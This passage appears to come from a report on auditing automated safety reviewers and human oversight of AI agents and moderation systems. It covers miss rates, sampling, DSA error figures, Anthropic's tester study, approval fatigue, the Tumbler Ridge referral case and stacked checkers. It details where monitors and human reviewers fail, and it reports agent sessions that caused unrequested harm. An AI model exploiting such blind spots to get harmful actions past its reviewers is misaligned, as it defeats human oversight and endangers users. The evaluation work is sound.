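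The overall miss rate is the average of these two groups' miss rates, weighted by group size: 64% × 70.3% + 36% × 100% = 81%. If file edits had made up only 5% of the violations, the same reviewer would have missed about 72% of all violations. Any company can change its published miss rate by choosing a different mix of cases, without improving the reviewer.

Even 70% is far above 17%, and the difficulty of the cases matters when comparing them. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions had each struck somebody as wrong, so many were probably easier to recognise. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's. Their labels also deserve some caution because a Claude model assigned them and may have shared some of the reviewer's errors, although people then verified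 the labels.

By August 2026, auto mode also had a miss rate of 11% on the commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers. The miss rate depends on the test set, so a company needs one set that resembles its own traffic, to estimate how many violations will get through, and another of difficult cases, to find weaknesses. An average of the two rates would describe neither set. The company should also count the actions that bypass the reviewer, because users suffer the same harm whether the reviewer approved an action or never saw it.

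### Auditing decisions after launch

Suppose a reviewer with Anthropic's rates, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% wrongful-block rate, makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, and 0.1% of the cases are violations. One day's decisions would look like this:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable cases | 3,996 | 995,004 | 999,000 |
| Total | 4,826 | 995,174 | 1,000,000 |

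Only 830 of the 4,826 blocks, about 17%, are justified. This share is the reviewer's *precision*. Auditing a random sample of 400 blocked cases would be enough to estimate it to within about 4 percentage points.

The misses are much harder to find. They make up 170 of 995,174 passed cases, or about 0.017%. The chance that a random audit of 1,000 passed cases contains no miss is (1 − 0.00017)^1,000, or about 84%, so an audit team that reports "no violations found in 1,000 cases" has learned very little. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the team would have to check about 17,500 passed cases, which would take more than 290 hours at a minute per case.

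Auditors can find misses faster by concentrating on cases the reviewer was unsure about. If the 10,000 passed cases with the highest violation scores contain 120 of the 170 misses, a random sample of 250 of those cases has a 95% chance of including at least one miss. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) uses simulations to show that sampling by a classifier's score, called stratified sampling, can greatly reduce the cost of estimating *recall*, the share of violations that a system catches.

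The auditors must weight such a sample before they calculate anything from it. Each of the 250 cases represents 40 in its group, so three misses among them imply about 120. The auditors must also keep sampling the other 985,174 passed cases, which the reviewer was confident about. If they check 750 of these in a day and find no misses, as they usually would, the result is still consistent with up to about 3,900 misses a day. After 30 days without a miss, that upper limit falls to about 130 a day. Oversampling uncertain cases quickly shows what kinds of mistakes the reviewer makes, but the slower random sample is needed to find out whether it is confidently passing something harmful.

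A company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, policy or threshold. For a new threshold, the team can reuse the stored scores and labels. A new policy may make some old labels wrong, so people have to relabel the affected cases first. For a new model, the team should run the old and new versions on the same held-out cases, so that people can read every case where the verdict changed.

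A company that rents its reviewer may not know when the model has changed. Badagi and colleagues warn that a cloud provider can update a model and change its behaviour throughout an application without the customer doing anything. The company can check for this by sending the reviewer the same set of cases every day and investigating when the scores change. Apollo Research expects to run future test campaigns when a reviewer has a new version or when the models under review become riskier.

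### Estimating prevalence from the reviewer's flags

Managers often want to know whether violations are becoming more common. The number of blocks is a poor guide because most blocks in the example are mistakes. If the company knows the reviewer's error rates, it can correct for them. Blocks consist of caught violations and wrongly blocked acceptable cases:

flag rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × wrongful-block rate

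Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing and which Lee and colleagues recommend for models that judge other models' answers:

prevalence = (flag rate − wrongful-block rate) / (catch rate − wrongful-block rate)

In the example, the flag rate is 0.4826%, the catch rate is 83% and the wrongful-block rate is 0.4%. The correction gives (0.4826% − 0.4%) / (83% − 0.4%), which is 0.1%, the true violation rate. If the company puts the wrongful-block rate at 0.45%, an error of 0.05 percentage points, the same calculation gives about 0.04%, less than half the true value.

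That error is realistic because a rate of 0.4% measured on 10,000 acceptable cases has a 95% interval from about 0.29% to 0.54%. The method of Lee and colleagues, which combines the uncertainty in the flag rate and in both error rates, gives a prevalence in this example of 0.1% plus or minus about 0.15 percentage points. The company could not tell whether violations were almost absent or twice as common as it thought. Reducing the margin to 0.05 percentage points would take roughly 100,000 labelled acceptable cases.

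Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a labelling budget. A small pilot gives rough error rates, and the remaining labels go mostly to the type of case that contributes more uncertainty. Here, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the acceptable cases, which outnumber violations by 999 to one. A team has to decide what it wants to measure, because estimating the miss rate requires labelled violations instead.

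Sometimes the flag rate is lower than the estimated wrongful-block rate, and the formula gives a negative prevalence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers, set the estimate to zero in such cases. Zero is a sensible entry for a table, but a manager should read it as "too few to measure with this reviewer". The study estimated its classifier's false-positive rate, 3.2%, from only 94 labelled cases, so it could not have detected anything as rare as the violations in the example.

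The correction still works if violations become more or less common, as long as the two error rates stay the same, but those rates may change. The 17% and 81% miss rates for auto mode came from different kinds of cases, and a new product can change the mix just as much. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a mismatch between the labelled cases and the real ones matters more as the denominator gets smaller. With a catch rate of 60% and a wrongful-block rate of 40%, the denominator is only 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the numerator becomes five in the estimate. The paper also warns against using one set of labelled cases to compare two models if the judge makes different errors on each model.

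### What appeals can reveal

Appeals are easy to count and come from outside the measuring team, but they give a poor estimate of the error rate because people who appeal are not typical. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by Meta employees, argue that appeals can instead set a minimum. If a platform reverses a removal after looking at the same evidence under the same rules, it has conceded that the removal was wrong. The true number of wrongful removals must be at least as high as the number of these reversals, however few people appeal.

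In their illustration, a platform removes a million items, promises that no more than 3% of removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%. It has failed to meet its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistaken or made out of goodwill. User reports can similarly reveal violations the platform missed. If it leaves an item up and later removes it after a report, under the same rules and on the same evidence, it has conceded that it should have removed the item the first time.

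This minimum may be very low. If 2% of the 3,996 wrongly blocked users in the daily example appeal and all of them win, the company records 80 reversals among 4,826 blocks. That shows only that at least 1.7% of blocks are wrong, when the true figure is 83%. A low number of successful appeals is therefore not evidence of quality. A company can also reduce the number by granting fewer appeals, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. It should track how many decisions people could appeal, how many they did appeal and how many it reversed, counting each reversal in the period of the original decision.

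### Error figures in platforms' public reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish error figures for their automated moderation. These systems mostly judge users' posts, but they are the closest public comparison for a company testing its own reviewer. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports under a common EU template, covering July to December 2025.

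| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of violations that these figures imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
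| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the least useful column. Facebook reports accuracy of 100% after rounding, although its system catches only about half of violations. Wei and colleagues rejected plain accuracy because a high score is easy to reach when violations are rare, and they interpreted the DSA's requirement as meaning precision and recall.

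The last column, calculated from the platforms' figures, shows that they cannot all have measured the same thing. If *v* is the share of cases that are violations, misses make up *v*(1 − recall) of all cases, and wrongful removals make up *v* × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Together they must equal 1 − accuracy, so accuracy, precision and recall determine *v*. TikTok's figures imply that about 96% of the cases it assessed were violations, which cannot be true of everything people post there. It may have assessed mainly material that its systems had already picked out. Snapchat's figures would require more violations than cases, so either they describe different sets of cases or Snapchat averaged them in a way that breaks the relationship.

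Taken at face value, the YouTube figure would mean that its system misses more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, while the company reports 99.96% recall for advertisements. A reader can't sensibly rank YouTube below Pinterest without knowing what each counted as a violation and where it looked.

A reviewer with a low error rate can still make many mistakes. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, writes that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them with no human review. If the precision of 97.6% from the previous half-year still applied, about 2.3 million of those automated removals were wrong.

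The averages may hide errors in particular languages, such as the Portuguese verb that triggered a violence score. The DSA requires the largest platforms to break the figures down by official EU language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The number of decisions is also in doubt. YouTube reported taking about 30 million measures, including removals, on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but the EU's public database, where platforms must file each decision, contained about 170,000.

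Most available appeal figures are totals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. That was about 30% of the 165 million decisions users had contested, according to Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. The 30% is not an error rate, because users contested only some decisions, presumably those they thought were wrong. For comparison, the eight platforms filed 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025 alone.

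*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (eucrim) reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. They had reviewed only about 1,800 cases, but the figure suggests that platforms reject many valid complaints. Some users may never reach a dispute body. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's procedure for challenging decisions did not comply with the DSA. An inadequate procedure would reduce appeals without making any decision more accurate.

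Platforms must describe how they calculated their figures, but the DSA does not define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed. The platform would then raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals. The DSA also does not require a platform to set a target in advance, so no published error rate can count as a failure. A company that supervises its own reviewer can avoid both problems by setting maximum miss and wrongful-block rates, and choosing the test set and labelling rule, before it looks at the results.

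## Putting people in the loop and testing whether they catch its errors

Human review is worth its cost only if people catch enough violations, and in one recent test they caught very few.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

Before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, users normally approved the agent's commands one by one. To compare that approach with auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The automated reviewer judged the same commands.

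| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer passed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6%, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the reviewer alone caught 800 commands and people alone caught 6. Together, they would have caught 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6%, so adding a person to the reviewer would have raised the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

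This gain is smaller than the testers' own catch rate would suggest. If their errors were independent of the reviewer's, they would have blocked about 13.6% of the 116 commands it passed, or 16. They blocked 6 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the reviewer caught. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people too. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that 5% runs from about 2% to 11%, but even 11% is below the testers' overall rate. A company that measures its staff on typical violations will probably overestimate how many of the reviewer's misses they would catch.

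The result also depends on how the company combines the two verdicts. The pair catches 943 if either the person or the software can block a command. If the person can release what the software blocked, the pair catches only the testers' 143. If both must object to block a command, it catches 137. These figures assume that people would decide as the testers did, although a warning from the software might make them more careful. When few commands should be blocked, many blocks are mistakes, so a company cannot just forbid people to release blocked cases. It has to test how well people tell the justified blocks from the others.

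The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, in which people who have approved a long series of harmless requests stop reading them. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized where in the session the dangerous command appeared. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the ones who reached 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

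The study has other limits. Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a disaster, although they may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The study tested only one kind of decision, whether to approve a single command. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

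Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the task, and a model graded the harm.

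### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for a single permission but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, which state a purpose they can compare with their own. It does not show that they find more dangers in plans. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind, and nobody has counted how many of the plans or requests were harmful.

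Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend larger decisions for a similar reason. They treat a reviewer's attention as scarce and want organisations to reserve it for matters that need human judgement. For example, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, while software checks whatever requires no judgement. But the paper also cites research that found experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This is risky because a user who approves a plan to "remove old files" has not yet approved a list of files.

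So people should probably review fewer, larger decisions, as long as something else checks the small ones. An agent's user could approve the plan and any irreversible step, while the automated reviewer compares each action with what the user approved. For a chatbot, a specialist could decide how the policy applies to a group of similar answers, such as 300 about medication, after reading a sample rather than every one. The specialist would then have the policy team amend the policy. A mistake in that decision would affect all 300 answers, so the company would need a second specialist to check it.

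Before relying on plan review, a company should repeat Anthropic's experiment, this time using plans, by inserting a harmful step into some of them and counting how many people notice. If the catch rate is close to 14%, asking fewer questions has saved time without improving safety.

### Evidence from other kinds of decision

Approving commands is an unusual job, but people also do badly at correcting software in other settings. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Across 370 measured effects, the combination performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so a company that compares its assisted staff only with unassisted staff will conclude that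 the arrangement works.

For supervising a reviewer, the average matters less than whether the people or the software were better at the task. Combining them beat either alone when the people were better, but did worse than the software alone when the software was better. The combination also tended to show losses on tasks that involved making a decision, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Most of these experiments used older systems and were not about safety, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a person who is worse than the reviewer at a certain kind of case should not have the final say on it merely because they are human.

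In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, though the participants' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

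The JRC result arises partly because a person can't see discrimination in a single decision. One rejected loan application looks like any other, and the discrimination appears only when somebody compares many decisions, so telling staff to be more alert would not help much. Similarly, if an automated reviewer blocks complaints in one dialect more often than the same complaints in another, the people who handle single cases will probably not notice. The company has to compare how often the reviewer blocks complaints in each dialect.

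Mitchell and colleagues list two related effects among the general obstacles to human oversight: automation bias and anchoring, in which a person who sees the machine's answer before forming a view tends to stay close to it. They add a long-term problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. A content specialist who only confirms the reviewer's verdicts may slowly lose the ability to reach a verdict without it.

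The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate a system. If tired staff approve almost everything, the company may take those approvals as evidence that the system is right and adjust it accordingly. An automated reviewer tuned on the staff's decisions would then become more lenient as the staff became more tired. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the loop remains a hypothesis, but it is still a good reason not to use routine approvals as correct labels unless somebody has checked a sample.

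### Ben Green's argument against requiring human oversight

If people catch so little, requiring them to oversee a system may do more than waste their time. Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan School of Information, made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

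1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms for important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. Research shows that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice and often fail to notice bias.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection to those whom the decisions affect.
4. It nevertheless makes the algorithm easier to accept. An agency can answer any criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the person in charge, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of the agency or the supplier.

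Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the proposal before the agency adopts it.

His fourth step fits the permission prompts in coding agents quite well. A company that asks for approval before every command can say that the user authorised whatever happened next, but that authorisation means little when users approve 97% of prompts and testers catch 14% of dangerous commands. Replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer removes this misleading claim, but the company can create another by describing its staff as the final safeguard without testing them.

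One possible reply is that the evidence is sound but the working conditions are at fault. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sterz and others, say that overseers must want to do the job well, be competent to do it and be rewarded for doing it well. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly write that human review can be nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Few of the experiments behind Green's second step gave people all of these. But the reply remains a prediction until somebody provides these conditions and measures the result, as Green asked.

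Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also assumes that overseers are fallible but reaches a different conclusion. Democracies limit officials' terms, require them to give reasons and let several people decide together, so that they don't have to rely on officials being wise. Laux applies such principles to the people who oversee AI, so that the institution is designed to allow for their mistakes. This makes the overseers easier to correct, but no better individually at spotting a violation.

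Another reply is that without required human review, people may have no way to appeal. A person who has lost an account to a faulty classifier needs someone who can listen to new facts and reverse the decision, even if that reviewer is no more accurate than the software on an average case. Green's argument is weaker against human review used for appeals, provided that the company does not cite its appeals staff as proof that the original decisions are safe.

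The law gives companies a reason to take the argument seriously. Rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act set out what an overseer must be able to do, but Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks give little attention to whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. A company could comply with the wording and still have reviewers who catch one violation in seven. Green wrote about governments, and a private company will rarely hold a public vote on its moderation software, but the burden of proof is easier to apply to companies. Anyone who proposes human review as a safeguard should state its measured catch rate, and the proposal should get no credit for the review without that figure.

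### Tumbler Ridge, where the flag reached people

In the coding study, people overlooked the danger. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI found a worrying ChatGPT account. People then examined the account, and their decision about it is disputed. On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), described the company's review in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to refer the matter to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company told journalists that the account was flagged for "furtherance of violent activities" and that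 a referral required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

Press reports and a lawsuit describe a disagreement that O'Leary does not mention. The Wall Street Journal, relying on anonymous sources, reported that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police (Castanet, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*). Some of them urged the company's leaders to do so, but the leaders decided against it, according to another summary of the Journal's report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. British Columbia's complaint, filed in California in September 2026, goes further, alleging that the reviewers had concluded that the user posed a credible risk and recommended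 a referral, which the leadership declined under a "higher threshold" (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). No court has yet ruled on that allegation. A US judge has ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, with some redactions, and they may provide more evidence (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

On any of these accounts, the automated system correctly caught the violation. An audit of its verdicts would have recorded that catch, and an audit of the human reviewers would have recorded a correct ban. Neither audit would have covered the referral decision, which had the greatest consequences.

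It is harder to say whether OpenAI's decision was wrong at the time. British Columbia claims that one call to the police could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. But the police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, as Castanet notes, and nobody can know what a further report would have changed. OpenAI had also argued that alerting the police too broadly could cause unintended harm. Its services have hundreds of millions of users, and many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or out of curiosity. The legal scholar Michael Geist took that side in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless apologised for not alerting the police.

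OpenAI later changed its rules. According to O'Leary, mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and the criteria allow for a user who never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account to the police. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, periodic checks of its detection thresholds and better detection of banned users who return. It had learned only after the shooting that the perpetrator had opened a second account.

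The date of the rule change matters because, if the new criteria were already in force before the attack, a review of closed cases might have led to a referral in time. O'Leary wrote in late February that the work with experts had begun "several months ago", which suggests that the criteria may have changed before the attack. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when they changed and received no answer. In March, Solomon asked for such a review, covering every message flagged in the previous year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

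OpenAI has since said that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it gave no baseline. Outsiders can't tell from the number alone whether the new criteria find more dangerous users or how many harmless people OpenAI refers to the police under them. To judge that, they would need to know how many cases reached human reviewers, how many the reviewers recommended for referral and how many of those leaders refused. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

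### Seeding cases with known answers

Anthropic's method also works as a routine test. The risk function mixes cases with known answers into the ordinary ones, and staff cannot tell which they are. Mitchell and colleagues call such cases canaries and suggest that someone who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The test measures both the share of planted violations that staff catch and the share of planted acceptable cases that they wrongly block, so nobody can score well by blocking everything. As in Anthropic's study, a wrong answer must have no effect outside the test.

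The seeds should include cases that the automated reviewer has actually missed, because typical violations give too favourable a result. Some seeds should carry a false "pass" verdict from the reviewer, while comparable ones carry no verdict. If staff catch 75% of the violations without a verdict and 50% of those marked "pass", automation bias is lowering their detection rate by about 25 percentage points. To test for discrimination, the company can seed pairs of cases that differ only in, say, the customer's gender or dialect, and give the two versions to different people.

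A test like this needs more cases than one person can judge. Suppose ten people each receive two seeded violations a day. After 20 working days, the team has judged 400, and if it has caught 300 of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 71% to 79%. One person who caught 30 out of 40 has the same 75% rate, but the interval runs from 60% to 86%. A monthly ranking of individuals would therefore mostly reflect chance. Mitchell and colleagues also object to such rankings because this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and people who fear for their jobs may learn to recognise the test cases instead of doing the work. Reporting results by team reduces both problems.

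### Limiting the workload

The company should use its own data to limit the number of cases per session. If the seeds appear at random positions, the risk function can compare the catch rate in the first hour with the rate in the third and set the limit before the rate declines. Average time per case is a useful second measure. Mitchell and colleagues would suspect that attention is failing when staff decide faster and faster but approve the same share of cases, or spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. Staff may also have become more skilled, so the company needs the seeded catch rate to tell which explanation is right.

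The limit determines how many reviewers the company needs, but so does the choice of software, because two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records. Two of them were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. For 10,000 cases, one person checking 100 a day would need about 39 working days with the first agent and 30 with the second.

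When more cases arrive than the team can handle, it is better to let low-stakes cases wait and to block the others until someone is free. Managers are tempted to shorten each review instead. The company should count the cases handled above the limit, since a limit that staff exceed every week is not being enforced.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

People can avoid anchoring if they record their own decision before the software shows them its verdict. They may then change their decision, but the log keeps both versions. The measure is how often people change from right to wrong, and how often from wrong to right, after seeing the verdict.

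Suppose the software is right in 90% of the cases staff see. Seeing its verdict raises their accuracy on those cases from 75% to 90%, but lowers it from 70% to 50% on the 10% where the software is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 74.5% to 86%, but they now correct only half of the software's errors instead of 70%, and the software alone would have been right in 90% of cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average, with people and AI together doing better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

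In that situation, the company should have people judge at least some cases without seeing the software's verdict. It could collect a blind judgement on every case and send only those that disagree with the software to a second person. With these numbers, about 30% of cases would produce a disagreement if each has only two possible answers, so the procedure is expensive and best suits high-stakes cases. Staff may also dislike it, since Mitchell and colleagues note that users seem to prefer systems that do less to counter overreliance. For ordinary cases, blind judgements on a random sample are enough to measure the bias.

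### Giving people authority to override

Managers often look at the override rate, the share of verdicts that people reverse, but a low rate can mean either that the software is usually right or that staff have given up disagreeing with it. Testing with seeded errors distinguishes the two. A more direct measure is the share of correct objections that change the outcome. If staff object to 40 seeded violations and the release still goes ahead in 15 of those cases because a manager overrules them or the software ignores the override, their lack of authority is a bigger problem than the violations they missed.

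Incentives can discourage overseers from using the authority they formally have. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers who neither benefit from approval nor have output targets. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people explain consequential decisions in their own words, which makes it harder to approve by reflex. An executive who overrules them should have to do the same. Tumbler Ridge shows why the company needs to record the reviewers' recommendation, who rejected it and why, whoever turns out to be right. The risk function can then count how often leaders overrule recommendations to act, and ask an independent expert to reassess a sample.

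### Naming the person and the deadline

Each type of escalation needs a named person who decides, a deputy and a deadline. A possible threat to life might require a decision within an hour, and a new feature that uses health data within five working days. The company must also say what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. An agent's command can stay blocked and a feature can stay unreleased, but a possible threat to life should go automatically to a more senior person on duty, because doing nothing is dangerous in that case.

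The company should measure the share of cases decided in time, the longest delays and the number of cases that reached the default. An average would be misleading, since if 99 cases are decided in ten minutes and one is forgotten for a week, the average is still under two hours. The company should also run planted test cases through the whole chain at night and at weekends, up to the point where someone would telephone the police. To pass, a team must choose the right action as well as the right label, so a team that bans a dangerous account but never considers a referral fails.

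Closed cases also need a deadline for re-review. Whenever the escalation criteria change, someone should apply the new criteria to recent cases that the old ones did not escalate, starting with those on which the reviewers disagreed. The company can record how many days this takes and how many decisions change.

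## Deciding whether the reviewer needs a second model to check it

If people catch as few violations as Anthropic's testers did, a company may want a second model to check the existing reviewer's verdicts. That model will make mistakes too, so it seems to need its own checker, and if every checker needs another, the chain never ends.

### Hurwicz on guarding the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a suspicious husband sets over his wife. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel prize lecture (2007), treats this as a question about enforcing rules. People can choose between legal and illegal strategies, and enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. A guard has the same choice, since he can take a bribe, so he needs a guard too. Each new guard would need another, and Hurwicz notes that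 an infinite number of guards is not usually available.

Hurwicz nevertheless thought that a finite chain of guards could work. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", have the integrity to obey the rules and enough power or respect to make others obey them. Voters can stand above all other guardians because they suffer from corruption and can dismiss officials who tolerate it. Three guards can form a circle in which each watches the next. Ambition may also be enough. In one of his examples, agency staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until judicial officials ran a sting that also advanced their careers. Hurwicz claimed only that such arrangements can succeed, and gave Prohibition as an example of a rule that nobody managed to enforce.

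Most of these answers concern motives. Hurwicz's guard knows the rule and is tempted to break it, but an automated reviewer that passes a violation has usually misclassified the case, and the threat of dismissal has no effect on it. Elections and careers can influence only the people responsible for the reviewer, and they can improve it only if they find out what it gets wrong.

### Why the checker need not be a model

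In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called for "AI Guardians", systems that check whether other AI systems have strayed from their programmers' guidelines and correct them if so. For example, a guardian could be installed in a self-driving car in case the car learned from other traffic that speeding is normal. The Etzionis argued that no person could follow such changes in real time, because the systems keep learning after launch, are often opaque and make many choices by themselves. In their proposal, the chain of checkers would end with people, who would have the final say over both kinds of system and could switch either off.

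This is a good argument for having an automated reviewer, but it does not show that the reviewer needs another model above it. Every reviewer makes mistakes and so needs checking, but the checker has to be a model only if nothing else could do the job. That is roughly true of screening a chatbot's answers, because every answer has to be screened. Checking the reviewer takes far fewer cases, because a sample is enough to estimate its error rates.

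The Etzionis' own comparison also counts against using a second model. They note that a household circuit breaker is quite reliable even though it is much less sophisticated than the electrical system it protects. A breaker responds to one measurable quantity, regardless of what the current is for. A fixed spending limit on an agent is more like a breaker than a second language model is.

The need for a check is also a matter of degree, not all or nothing as the regress requires. A company should add another check only while it prevents more loss than it causes. If each reviewer misses 10% of violations and their errors are independent, one reviewer lets through 10 of every 100 violations, two let through 1 and three let through 0.1. The company can then stop at two or three reviewers, although none is infallible. The difficulty is that their errors may not be independent.

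### What a second reviewer changes

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of violations, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one reviewer says nothing about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that both miss exactly the same violations. The share that both miss is:

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

The *m*² term is the share of violations that both reviewers would miss if their errors were independent, and the remaining term accounts for the correlation between their errors. If *m* is 10%, both miss 1% of violations when ρ is 0. When ρ is 0.5, they both miss 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5.5%. The second reviewer then misses 55% of the violations the existing one missed, although it misses only 10% of violations overall.

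The same formula gives the share of acceptable cases that both reviewers would wrongly block. The table uses a wrongful-block rate of 2% for each and assumes the same correlation for both kinds of error.

| Rule | Misses, ρ = 0 | Misses, ρ = 0.5 | Wrongful blocks, ρ = 0 | Wrongful blocks, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Either may block | 1% | 5.5% | 3.96% | 2.98% |
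| Both must agree to block | 19% | 14.5% | 0.04% | 1.02% |

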